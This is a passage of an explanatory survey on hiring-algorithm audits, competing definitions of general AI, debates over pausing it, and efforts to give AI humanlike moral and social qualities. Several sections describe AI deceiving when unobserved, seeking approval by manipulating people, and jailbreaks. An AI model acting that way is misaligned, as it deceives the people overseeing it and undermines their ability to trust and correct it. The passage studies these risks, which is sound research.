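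A weak audit can do harm if people trust it. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Many of these faults have known remedies. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) includes checks on a company's governance and risk assessment as well as the statistics. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure each position separately, and Gerchick and colleagues want a public archive of old audits, because some employers now overwrite them. These remedies require access to company records and people to examine them rather than a scientific breakthrough, so another dollar for investigators would probably help New York's job applicants more than another dollar for fairness metrics.

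Critics also say that rules arrive too late. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a September report by the New York City Public Advocate, found that enacted AI laws were still few and narrow despite the many bills. The European Union has postponed its AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to December 2027. Even a yearly audit can be out of date if the employer has since switched models, and the results of Gao and colleagues suggest that the new model's bias could run in the opposite direction. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring instead. In Barcelona the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3 in five years, so an audit's result would have depended heavily on the year it was done.

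The best reply is that older laws already apply. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many of the largest American companies use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The claims rest on existing anti-discrimination law, which did not need updating for each new kind of software. The ruling did not decide whether Workday discriminated. Lawsuits are also slow, and applicants cannot bring one until they find out that a program turned them down.

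## General AI as a research goal

Hiring software does one job, so an auditor can check how well and how fairly it does it. General AI would be able to do almost any intellectual job, and people disagree about how to tell whether a company has built it. This disagreement affects contracts and laws as well as research, and some critics think it is a good reason to stop pursuing general AI.

### Competing definitions

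Most definitions of general AI are based on how a system's abilities compare with a person's, how much paid work it can do, or how efficiently it learns.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures AI against the range and level of skill of a well-educated adult, using the kind of tests that psychologists give to humans. The tests cover broad abilities, such as memory and speed, and many narrower ones, such as spotting the rule behind a set of examples. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the AI systems of the time had very uneven abilities, doing well where knowledge helped and very badly at storing long-term memories.

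*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is not a fixed standard. People differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine the scores. Specifying a well-educated adult helps a little, but a surgeon and an accountant are both well educated and cannot do each other's jobs. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human thinking is not very general, and recommends judging systems by how fast they adapt to new tasks.

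OpenAI's charter defines general AI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft signed an agreement with a different definition, under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a very good system for targeting adverts could count as AGI, while a general system that the company gave away could fail to qualify.

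The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. He argues that high scores on ordinary tests show skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains. His ARC-AGI puzzles are therefore meant to be unfamiliar. Humans solve them easily, but the best entry in the 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private set, according to Aguilera Briones.

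Three imaginary candidates show how far apart these definitions are:

| Candidate | Matches a well-educated adult? | Outperforms humans at most paid work? | Learns new tasks efficiently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that has practised most existing jobs on millions of examples each, and would need millions more for a new one | No: it has the knowledge but learns too poorly | Yes | No |
| A program that learns any puzzle from three examples but knows no law, medicine or history | No | No | Yes |
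| A good accountant | Yes | No | Yes |

The accountant fails the economic test, as any person would, because no single person can outperform others at most kinds of work. The test may still be useful to an investor, but it is an odd definition of human-level intelligence.

Aguilera Briones similarly applied several definitions of AGI to a real claim, that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests or learning efficiency. The economic definition gave no clear answer without evidence about how much labour AI was replacing. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another assessor might disagree on the details. AI has also improved a great deal since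 then, and a newer system might pass more of the tests, although the tests would still measure different things.

The definition of general AI matters most when something depends on it, such as a contract or regulation that takes effect when general AI arrives. Whoever wrote the definition then controls the date. Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by an AI company to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The standard could be good, but outsiders would be right to want a say in it.

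Governments can often avoid the problem of deciding what counts as AGI by asking about specific abilities. In a discussion on global risk reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants wanted to know whether a system could automate much of research and development, operate alone for long periods or affect military outcomes. A defence ministry that knows the answers gains little from also knowing whether the system is AGI.

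### What people hope to gain

General intelligence is an appealing research goal because it would help with almost every other goal. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) calls it a "meta-capability", an ability that makes it easier to acquire others. Humans used theirs to develop clothing, agriculture and medicine. An artificial version could in principle work on nearly any intellectual problem.

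The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes several motives for pursuing general AI in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Companies hope to capture a large part of the world's economic output, which totals about $100 trillion a year, by replacing human labour. Governments talk about economic and scientific leadership, but Aguirre thinks they privately expect a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons and fear that a rival will get there first. Others hope to cure all diseases, reverse ageing or make breakthroughs in energy and space travel. Aguirre suspects that the underlying motive is power, with each competitor convinced it would use that power best. He wants to stop these projects, so his account of what their leaders privately think deserves some caution.

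Scientific understanding is an older motive for building general AI than profit, and the two can conflict. Engineers build a language model by adjusting a huge set of numbers until the model performs well. Aguirre compares trying to understand those numbers to looking for thoughts by peering into a brain. A company could build general AI this way, make a lot of money from it and still be unable to explain how intelligence works.

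Some of the hoped-for benefits may not require general AI. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that only predicts the shapes of proteins, has accelerated science. Aguirre thinks specialised tools could deliver most of what people want. Supporters of general AI can reply that someone first had to see that protein shapes were a suitable problem and then spend years building a system to predict them. These supporters want to automate that work too.

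In 2020, Baum and two colleagues counted 72 general AI projects in 37 countries. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT and gives a small university group the same weight as OpenAI. A new count could vary greatly depending on how a general AI project is defined.

### The Beijing institute

Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks companies are going in the wrong direction. In remarks published in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he said that most people at companies who talk about AGI have not researched it deeply and use the term to raise money. He describes general AI as an agent that grows step by step. His institute, a state-backed non-profit, tries to build agents that act on their own values. An agent that valued tidiness might clean up a spill without being told to.

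Zhu's team started its agent, a simulated child called Tong Tong, in a small room, whereas commercial laboratories usually start with an enormous amount of text. The room had a desk and some toys, which Tong Tong learned to pick up, move and stack. The team then gave it space to walk, dance and turn somersaults, and later a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine, where simulated parents, grandparents and a younger brother joined it. The team next added a kindergarten and "AI Town", where Tong Tong had to deal with different kinds of people to find out who was responsible for a cat.

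This approach has a serious argument behind it. A 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, points out that text leaves out much of the common sense that writers assume their readers share. An agent that only watches videos also cannot learn how to act, whereas one that can push a cup off a table can test and correct its ideas about causes.

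But the same report concedes that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes, and asks whether simulated agents are "doomed to succeed". Programmers decide what can happen in a simulation, so they may give the agent only problems it can solve. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats physical abilities as making a system more general, but not as a requirement. Language models now complete hours of research work without a body, which is also hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence must begin with one.

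Zhu says Tong Tong proves his view of general AI. Tong Tong's progress from a desk to a town shows that his team can build more complicated settings and an agent that acts in them. To find out how general the agent is, outsiders would have to put it in settings its designers had not prepared, give a language model the same tasks, and compare how much help each needed.

Zhu's institute is also a poor guide to China as a whole. Chinese academics and companies disagree about what AGI means, as Geopolitechs notes, and a company's public statements often express one person's opinion. Chinese officials say less about AGI than American officials do, which leads some Americans to imagine a secret programme like the Manhattan Project. This speculation makes it easier to believe in a race, whether or not China is pursuing one.

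### What researchers want

The AAAI surveyed the field for its 2025 report and received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 53% were in North America and a fifth were students. Their answers on general AI were cautious but not hostile:

- 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly, according to O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*
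- 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place, according to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing*.
- 82% wanted AGI to be under public control if private companies developed it, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. TechSpot describes this as public ownership, which is a more radical demand.

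The 77% of these researchers who put the balance of risks and benefits first did not necessarily oppose general AI. If the same people answered the first two questions, at least 47% both chose that priority and opposed a halt. The 70% who opposed a halt may not all have liked the research, since RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes this majority as people who either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one.

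The percentages may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% chose the one on AI with a physical body. Those who chose the questions on general AI probably have stronger opinions about it than their colleagues. Most respondents (76%) thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but they answered before the recent improvements in AI agents, so this result is now a poor guide to the technology.

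O'Donovan and colleagues ran a larger survey in mid-2024. They invited researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses; the response rate was 7.6%. About 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. When asked for their main worry, 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and 4% named alignment and control. More chose malicious use, misinformation or lost jobs. Respondents gave only their main worry, so someone who named misinformation might also have been quite worried about extinction.

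Researchers' enthusiasm for AI did not always extend to developing it quickly. Tech Brew (2025), reporting on what appears to be the same survey, found that four in ten researchers thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should. In the AAAI survey, about 56% of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety wanted better coordination between researchers working on short-term and long-term problems. Neither survey gives much support to halting AI development or to racing ahead with it.

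### Is it a poor target?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as the "north star" of their field. They describe six traps and argue that talk of AGI makes them worse.

The first trap is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. The second is bad science. If a goal is vague, researchers can run an experiment without saying what result would count as failure, and present whatever they find as progress. The third is treating the goal as purely technical. Deciding which abilities make a machine intelligent involves deciding which abilities are valuable, much as defining health involves a view about how people should live.

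The fourth trap is that money, fashion or luck can make a goal popular without good reasons. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this once worked against neural networks, which the field neglected for decades while industry invested in programs based on experts' rules. They call the fifth trap "generality debt". An engineer can test a hiring tool on job applications, but there are no normal conditions for testing a system that is supposed to do everything. Promising generality lets developers put off deciding what the system is for. The last trap is exclusion. A system for everyone will affect people who had no say in its design, and the cost of computing leaves even leading universities with little influence.

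Their remedy is to pursue many specific goals, involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them, and spread computing power more evenly among them.

Bender objects to the search for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do. She does not object to wanting a program to work on data it has not seen, or to using one type of algorithm for several tasks. Researchers have treated large collections of images or mixed sets of language tasks as good enough substitutes for generality, and then claimed to have achieved "visual understanding" or "natural language understanding". She adds that programs for folding proteins, playing chess and translating are separate, purpose-built systems, and that calling them all AI creates the illusion of a single flexible machine.

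She is right about many AI products, but today's language models do not fit her description. Researchers reported in 2023 that a single system, GPT-4, could solve new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. That range of abilities may or may not count as general intelligence.

The most obvious reply to these critics is to improve the definition and keep the goal. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", for example, rates systems separately on how well they perform and how many kinds of tasks they can handle, so people can at least see where they disagree. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such work helps. They still object to the goal because people usually want AGI to unite the field around one large aim, which conflicts with having many aims, and because the term attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.

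Some of their evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion. To show the harm of excluding people, they cite image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas. That is a good reason to involve more people in design and testing, but the software was a narrow tool, and its failure didn't depend on anyone pursuing general AI. They also suggest that if the field must have a single overarching aim, it should be to support and benefit human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI. They could reply, correctly, that there are established ways to check whether a product meets its users' needs, but those methods work because someone has already specified the product and the users.

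Their comparison with health suggests a more moderate conclusion. Doctors do not agree on a definition of health, but medicine still makes progress because they work on particular diseases. An AI laboratory can likewise pursue general AI through specific projects, such as better long-term memory, and report honestly whether each one worked. The critics have a much stronger case against a funder or legislator who relies on the term alone, because a grant for "progress towards AGI" could pay for almost anything.

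### Stop, slow down or continue

Aguirre wants governments to stop the development of general AI, which he defines as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. Developers could still build what he calls "Tool AI", which might be extremely capable but would not have all three at that level. For example, they could build a brilliant protein-folding program or a versatile assistant that needs constant supervision.

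His plan relies on controlling computation:

1. Companies would measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI.
2. Governments would set hard caps on both, partly enforced by security features in the chips.
3. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. Those building weaker systems would get legal protection.
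4. The most capable systems would need guarantees of safety and control before development, with lighter rules for the rest.

Aguirre thinks inspectors could enforce the caps because only a few companies make the specialised chips. But a cap on computation gets weaker as researchers find ways to get the same capability from less computation, so governments would have to keep lowering it. The limits on Tool AI would also be hard to enforce. Aguirre suggests combining tools into larger systems under human oversight, but a customer could build the same system without the oversight.

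The main argument for stopping is that slower development would not remove the danger. Aguirre thinks AI smarter than humans would be inherently uncontrollable. Even if it reliably obeyed someone, he argues, it could concentrate power in a few companies, make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop and push rival states towards war. He does not rule out building more independent systems later, if people learn how to do it safely and decide together that they want to.

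Surveys suggest that many Americans sympathise. In an October 2025 poll of 2,000 adults, 64% wanted work on superhuman AI suspended until it was proven safe, or banned outright, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, commissioned the poll, so the wording of the questions deserves a close look. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that most respondents also opposed developing human-level AI until it was proven safe and controllable. The public statement against superintelligence released the same week was narrower, because someone could sign it and still want AI that matches humans without far surpassing them.

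A ban on general AI would also do little to help the job applicants discussed in the previous section, because Aguirre's rules would treat hiring programs like those from pymetrics as ordinary tools.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and protect its weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy). Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable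 to work that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Pausing alone also has limits, because if Anthropic's competitors carry on at full speed, the world may get the same AI at nearly the same time from a different company.

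Amodei therefore wants legislation as well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Amodei's five principles. The first three are mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. The fourth is a speed limit to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and the fifth is pacing the frontier as a whole. Evaluators with that access would have a great advantage over New York's hiring auditors, who depend on what employers and vendors choose to give them.

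Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This gap is important because the value of slowing down depends on whether the safety problems can be solved. If they are difficult but solvable, slowing down helps because researchers can use the extra weeks to work on them. If Aguirre is right that nobody can control such a system, Amodei's policy only delays the disaster. Aguirre has not proved his claim either, but governments do not need proof to refuse permission for something dangerous.

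Andrew Ng would continue pursuing general AI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2025, he dismissed fears that AGI would escape human control and said AI was a tool that would do immense good as it became cheaper and more widely available. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, strongly disagreed, according to RCR Wireless' *AGI at Davos*. Continuing would appeal to anyone with a disease that faster research might cure. It also avoids the need for an international agreement that governments might never reach or might secretly break.

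Continuing AGI research is compatible with strict rules, as the AAAI respondents who opposed a halt but wanted public control of AGI presumably believed. It depends on being able to correct mistakes after they happen. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty hiring program, which an employer can switch off, but much less safe for a system that can copy itself, act for weeks without supervision or help design its successor. Someone who shares Ng's confidence has little reason to fund long-term AI safety, but should still want to fund near-term ethics, because a cheap and widely available tool can discriminate against many people.

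## What artificial humanity means and how it is attempted

A machine could meet any of the definitions of general AI in the previous section without caring about anyone or feeling anything. Artificial humanity would add care and feeling. But the phrase has no settled meaning, and the projects that fit it aim to build quite different things.

### Larrey's book

Philip Larrey, a Catholic priest and philosopher, published a book called *Artificial Humanity* in 2019. Boston College's *The Catholic Church and AI* describes it as a philosophical analysis of what AI means for humanity, and Larrey's arguments are mostly about how machines differ from people. In an article about the book for Religion & Liberty Online, he says that rational intelligence and free action make us human. In his view, an AI system can at best choose among options, but it cannot decide, because deciding requires a will.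 He also asks whether a sufficiently advanced AI could have a soul, in the ancient Greek sense of whatever makes a living thing alive.

The distinction between choosing and deciding is hard to apply. A chess program compares a huge number of moves and plays one of them, which Larrey would presumably call choosing. He describes a will as "a capacity for willfulness", but an engineer can't tell from this what the program is missing, and an observer can't tell how to check for it. Larrey makes a more useful point in Inside the Vatican's *An interview with Fr. Philip Larrey, PhD*, where he says that chatbots simulate understanding. People can easily mistake the simulation for real understanding.

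Other writers use similar terms differently. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* defines "human-grade" AI as having both humanlike reasoning and a humanlike capacity for joy and suffering, which combines general AI with one part of artificial humanity. "Artificial Humanities", a phrase associated with Nina Beguš, is a different project. According to the newsletter article *Artificial Humanities*, Beguš wants to move away from asking whether machines can become more like us.

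### Five qualities

Artificial humanity can refer to at least five qualities, and a machine could imitate each of them without having it.

| Quality | What a machine with it would do | What could pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | Work out what is right or wrong, even in unfamiliar cases | Repeating the most common answer in its training text |
| Empathy | Recognise what someone else feels, and perhaps share it | Printing "That sounds hard" whenever a message mentions a funeral |
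| Social motives | Care how other people are doing or what they think of it | Being polite because polite machines sell more |
| Selfhood | Represent itself as one continuing individual with a past and aims of its own | Using the word "I" |
| Feeling | Have experiences that are good or bad for it | Groaning when something hits a sensor |

A machine could have one of these qualities without the others. A program that advised a hospital's ethics committee might reason well about new cases but have no feelings. A chatbot built for fraud would have to be good at recognizing when its victim was lonely or frightened, but its makers would not want it to care. A machine might feel pain as a mouse does without understanding right and wrong. A warehouse robot could keep a detailed record of its own damage and past mistakes, which is a thin form of selfhood, without caring what the people it works with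 think of it.

The difference between having a quality and imitating it matters more for some qualities than for others. If a machine is honest only because its trainers punished every lie they caught, it may start lying when nobody can catch it. An imitation of moral judgement or social motives may therefore eventually fail in a way that people can observe, but an imitation of feeling may never fail. Two robots could pull back from a flame in exactly the same way even if only one of them felt pain.

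Some researchers avoid this problem by defining emotion by what it does. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of theories and debates, describes AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that a machine's emotions correspond to built-in cost signals and a trained component that predicts future costs. On this view, a robot that slows down on ice because it predicts that falling would have a high cost has an equivalent of fear, while a toy that screams when dropped does not. This definition leaves open whether the robot feels afraid. LeCun thinks autonomous machines will inevitably have such emotions. If he is right, anyone who builds general AI that acts on its own will also build this part of artificial humanity, without a separate budget.

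### Writing down a character

AI companies already try to give language models a character by writing one down and training the model to fit it. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, dates from 2022 and works roughly as follows:

1. The company writes a list of principles, called a constitution.
2. The model drafts an answer to a request, criticises the draft using the principles and rewrites it.
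3. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the constitution. Further training rewards answers like the ones it picked.

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret. The first draft might explain how. The criticism would be that this violates the partner's privacy, and the second draft would be a refusal with a suggestion to talk to the partner. After enough of this training, the model tends to give the second kind of answer straight away.

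The main evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Constitutional AI has made models more resistant to them. OpenAI's related method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to consult written policies in its reasoning before it answers. Models trained this way also resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests. These results help people who use chatbots today, so a written character is partly a tool of near-term ethics.

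But these results measure only the models' answers. A model that had absorbed a principle and a model that had only learned what the company's tests reward could both refuse the same jailbreak. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, argues that such methods do not show which kind of model a company has built. To tell them apart, testers would need situations very different from the training examples, and situations where the model has no sign that anyone is checking. Selfhood and feeling are even harder to test this way. If a constitution told a model to describe itself as calm, the model would probably do so, and that description would be very weak evidence that it was calm.

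One advantage of a written constitution is that outsiders can read it if the company publishes it. The company can also easily amend it when a principle turns out badly. After an amendment, however, a test of a model trained on the old version may not apply to a model trained on the new one. Wyrick also cites critics who object that the method lets developers make moral decisions that affect everyone who uses the model.

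### Adding Buddhist principles

Laukkonen and colleagues want to go further than rules and build what they call a "Wise World Model", in which good conduct follows from how the system understands the world. They take four principles from Buddhist traditions:

- Mindfulness: continuously monitoring one's own reasoning and aims.
- Emptiness: treating every belief and goal as provisional.
- Non-duality: not drawing a sharp line between oneself and others.
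- Boundless care: concern for the suffering of all beings.

They suggest three ways to use these principles. A company could put them in a model's constitution, or reward the model for reasoning steps that follow them. The most ambitious option is to design a system whose internal balance depends partly on other beings' welfare, so that it registers harm to someone else as something wrong with itself.

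Their experiment tested something much simpler. They gave 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of requests likely to produce harmful answers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o with and without extra instructions based on the principles. GPT-4o then graded its own answers from 0 to 100.

| Extra instruction | Mean score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| Prior relaxation (the model first lists its own biases) | 68.9 | 9.4 |
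| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

Every gain except the one for emptiness was statistically significant. Combining the principles raised scores by almost one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.96), a large effect.

The grading makes it hard to know what improved. Harmfulness counted for only 20% of the score, while wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance together counted for 40%. If the combined instruction had raised only those three, by 38 points each, the total would have risen by about 15 points without any answer becoming less harmful. The instruction for GPT-4o included showing compassion and being honest about uncertainty, and the grader gave marks for both.

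The published examples include both kinds of change. When asked for the easiest way to damage someone's moral reputation, GPT-4o normally offered some advice, but with the combined instruction it declined and suggested a respectful conversation, which is a real improvement in safety. When asked for help cheating on a test, it normally refused in one line, while with the boundless care instruction it refused more kindly and at much greater length. The grader was instructed to prefer answers like the longer refusal to "just simple refusals", so it would probably score higher even though neither answer helped anyone cheat.

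A better experiment would use human graders, or at least a different model, and would include an equally long instruction in ordinary words, such as a request to consider who might get hurt. The Buddhist content might add nothing to that. The pilot also left GPT-4o unchanged, as Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge, so it shows that the model can follow an instruction to write compassionately, which is far from having compassion built into it.

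### Looking for mirror neurons

In a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, Wyrick looked for something like empathy inside small artificial neural networks, rather than in their answers. Wyrick asked whether the networks would develop an equivalent of mirror neurons, which are brain cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do the same thing. Researchers first identified mirror neurons in macaques in the early 1990s, and many think similar systems in humans contribute to empathy.

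The networks learned a simple game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, move along a strip of ground 32 spaces long and lose energy on rough terrain. Running out of energy stands in for distress and leaves a character stuck. Because the strip scrolls only when both move forward, one stuck character eventually stops both. At each turn a character can hop one space, jump for a fly to regain energy, leap five spaces, or help by giving up one unit of energy so that the other gains two.

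Wyrick generated about six million game states from random play and wrote a function that labelled each one with roughly the best action for Frog. The networks learned to reproduce these labels. Wyrick tried 50 configurations and saved more than 3,500 snapshots during training.

To find mirror neurons, Wyrick measured how much each artificial neuron's average activity rose when Frog was in distress and how much it rose when Toad was. The smaller of the two increases is the neuron's mirror score, so a neuron that responds to only one character scores low. The average over the whole network is the Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index. Two neurons from a network that chose the labelled action 92% of the time show the difference:

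| | Neither in distress | Frog in distress | Toad in distress | Both in distress | Mirror score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 7 | 0.0027 | 0.0543 | 0.0393 | 0.1293 | 0.0366 |
| Neuron 11 | 0.0300 | 0.0345 | 0.0956 | 0.0363 | 0.0045 |

Neuron 7 responds to either character's distress, while neuron 11 responds mainly to Toad's. Four of the 17 neurons in the network's first layer behaved like neuron 7.

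A simpler explanation than empathy is possible. The game data marks any character in distress with a 9, so a neuron that detected any 9 would get a good mirror score without representing self or other. Two 9s would also activate it more strongly than one, as happened with neuron 7. Wyrick interprets the strong response to double distress differently. When both characters are marked 9, the network can't easily tell which one is Frog, and Wyrick compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people choose fair rules because they don't know what position they will occupy. Giving Frog's and Toad's distress different numbers would help decide between these explanations, and the test would take little compute, since Wyrick trained the networks on a laptop.

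Wyrick then traced three paths from these neurons to actions. In the first, the mirror neurons fed almost exclusively into leaping, which gets Frog away from rough ground. In the second, neurons that distinguish Toad from Frog led to helping, with no contribution from the mirror neurons. The third combined both kinds of neuron and also led to helping. Wyrick regards this third path as a basis for affective empathy, which involves sharing another's feeling, but the neurons that distinguish Toad had larger combined weights in it than the mirror neurons did. The path that relied most purely on mirroring protected Frog. Wyrick also discusses a similar known problem with human empathy, in which people overwhelmed by someone else's pain may try to relieve their own discomfort instead of helping.

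The networks also helped because Wyrick's training labels specified when to help, so the experiment can't show that mirroring produces kindness in a system that nobody has taught to be kind. In Wyrick's theory, the probability that mirror neurons emerge is proportional to the product of two functions. The first depends on the network's economy, meaning how complex its inputs are for its size and how many errors it makes. The second depends on how much the players depend on and resemble each other. Wyrick doesn't specify either function, so the theory doesn't predict how often mirror neurons should appear.

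The index peaked early in training, once a network had basic competence, and then fell as the network continued to improve. If larger systems behave the same way, training a model to be as capable as possible may remove the mirroring that this method would rely on for safety.

Changing a network's internal representations is a stronger test of whether they affect behavior than looking for patterns in them. Laukkonen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to process inputs about themselves and inputs about others more similarly, which reduced deception. The result is evidence that this overlap can affect behavior, but it does not show that the models became more empathetic.

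### Copying human social drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, wants to write social motives into a machine's reward function, the code that scores what happens to the machine and so shapes what it learns to want. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) starts from a scenario he finds frightening. Someone has discovered how the human brain produces intelligence and has built a machine that learns in a similar way, but the machine lies and cheats when doing so benefits it. Its programmers ask Byrnes what to change. He aims to prevent catastrophe, so his plan belongs to long-term AI safety as well as to artificial humanity.

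He would add two rewards based on human drives:

- Sympathy Reward: the machine gets a positive reward from thinking that someone it regards as a friend feels pleasure, and a negative one from thinking that the friend feels displeasure.
- Approval Reward: the same thing happens when the friend is thinking about the machine.

Byrnes thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous, because a powerful machine that wanted only to make people feel good might keep everyone permanently drugged. A drive for approval would add the desire to be someone others admire, and with it pride, respect for norms and respect for what people actually want. But a machine that wanted only approval might manipulate people into giving it. Byrnes would leave out the human drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights, although he worries that a machine without spite might be worse at simulating what people feel.

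For either reward to work, the code has to recognise when a person is pleased. This is difficult because a brain, or a machine like one, learns its concepts from experience, and they do not come with labels such as "my friend is happy". Byrnes's proposed solution starts from how he thinks the brain solves the same problem. As Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains, he divides the brain into a subsystem that learns during life and a mostly hardwired one that steers the learning by setting goals and rewards. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he first published in 2024 and revised in May 2026, he suggests that the two work together as follows:

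1. Hardwired circuits detect simple signs of another person, such as a face or a voice, and switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of a person".
2. The learning subsystem discovers what tends to accompany this signal, so that merely thinking about someone can also switch it on.
3. Involuntary attention controls what the brain learns from each moment. Someone who sees a spider while daydreaming about a singer comes to fear spiders and not the singer.
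4. When the "person" signal is on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily sensations. The steering subsystem can then treat any feeling that the learning subsystem produces at that moment as the other person's.

Byrnes is very confident about the first two steps and fairly confident about the other two. He calls his account of how particular social instincts arise from these steps much more speculative.

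A machine would need labelled concepts of human emotions, a way to ensure it used them when thinking about people, and code that turned them into reward. Engineers might get the labels by letting the machine watch many videos and then finding the concepts it had formed. They could use ordinary face and speech recognition to direct its attention to people. They could also choose whose approval it cared about. Byrnes notes that parents have less control over whose approval their teenagers care about.

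He spends much of the plan on how it could fail. The machine might care about the wrong things, ignoring some people or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It might be honest only because it has a small chance of getting caught, and that chance would disappear once it was far more capable than the people watching it. Its desire for people to feel pleasure might gradually override its respect for norms, perhaps by leading it to change them.

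On the last problem, Byrnes argues that there should be a useful range of strengths for Sympathy Reward, because it overrides everything else if it is too strong and does nothing if it is too weak. But the settings between these extremes need not be safe, since the machine's behaviour could go straight from indifferent to dangerous as engineers increased the reward's strength. Byrnes admits that his argument is not conclusive and that he does not know the right setting.

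Byrnes's answer to the problem of getting caught depends on how the machine comes to value honesty. People can take pride in something because those they admire value it, or because they already loved it. A girl might be proud of her chess because the older children respect good players, or because she has always enjoyed the game. Byrnes distrusts the first route for machines because a machine could earn the same approval by seeming honest, which is easier to learn than being honest. He prefers to give the machine a strong dislike of confusion and let this develop into pride in finding and sharing the truth, as he believes happened to him. The result would be a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that advises people on how to survive more dangerous AI.

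Nobody has tested the plan as a whole, because the kind of machine it requires does not exist. Parts of it could be tested earlier, for example by giving simple learning agents the two rewards in different strengths and seeing whether a stable middle range appears. The main evidence for now is that human social drives sometimes produce kind and honest people. Because they also produce cruel and dishonest ones, Byrnes next wants to study how differences in innate drives lead to differences in personality. He expects the plan to fail but calls it his favourite because every alternative he can think of looks worse.

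### Machines that must keep themselves intact

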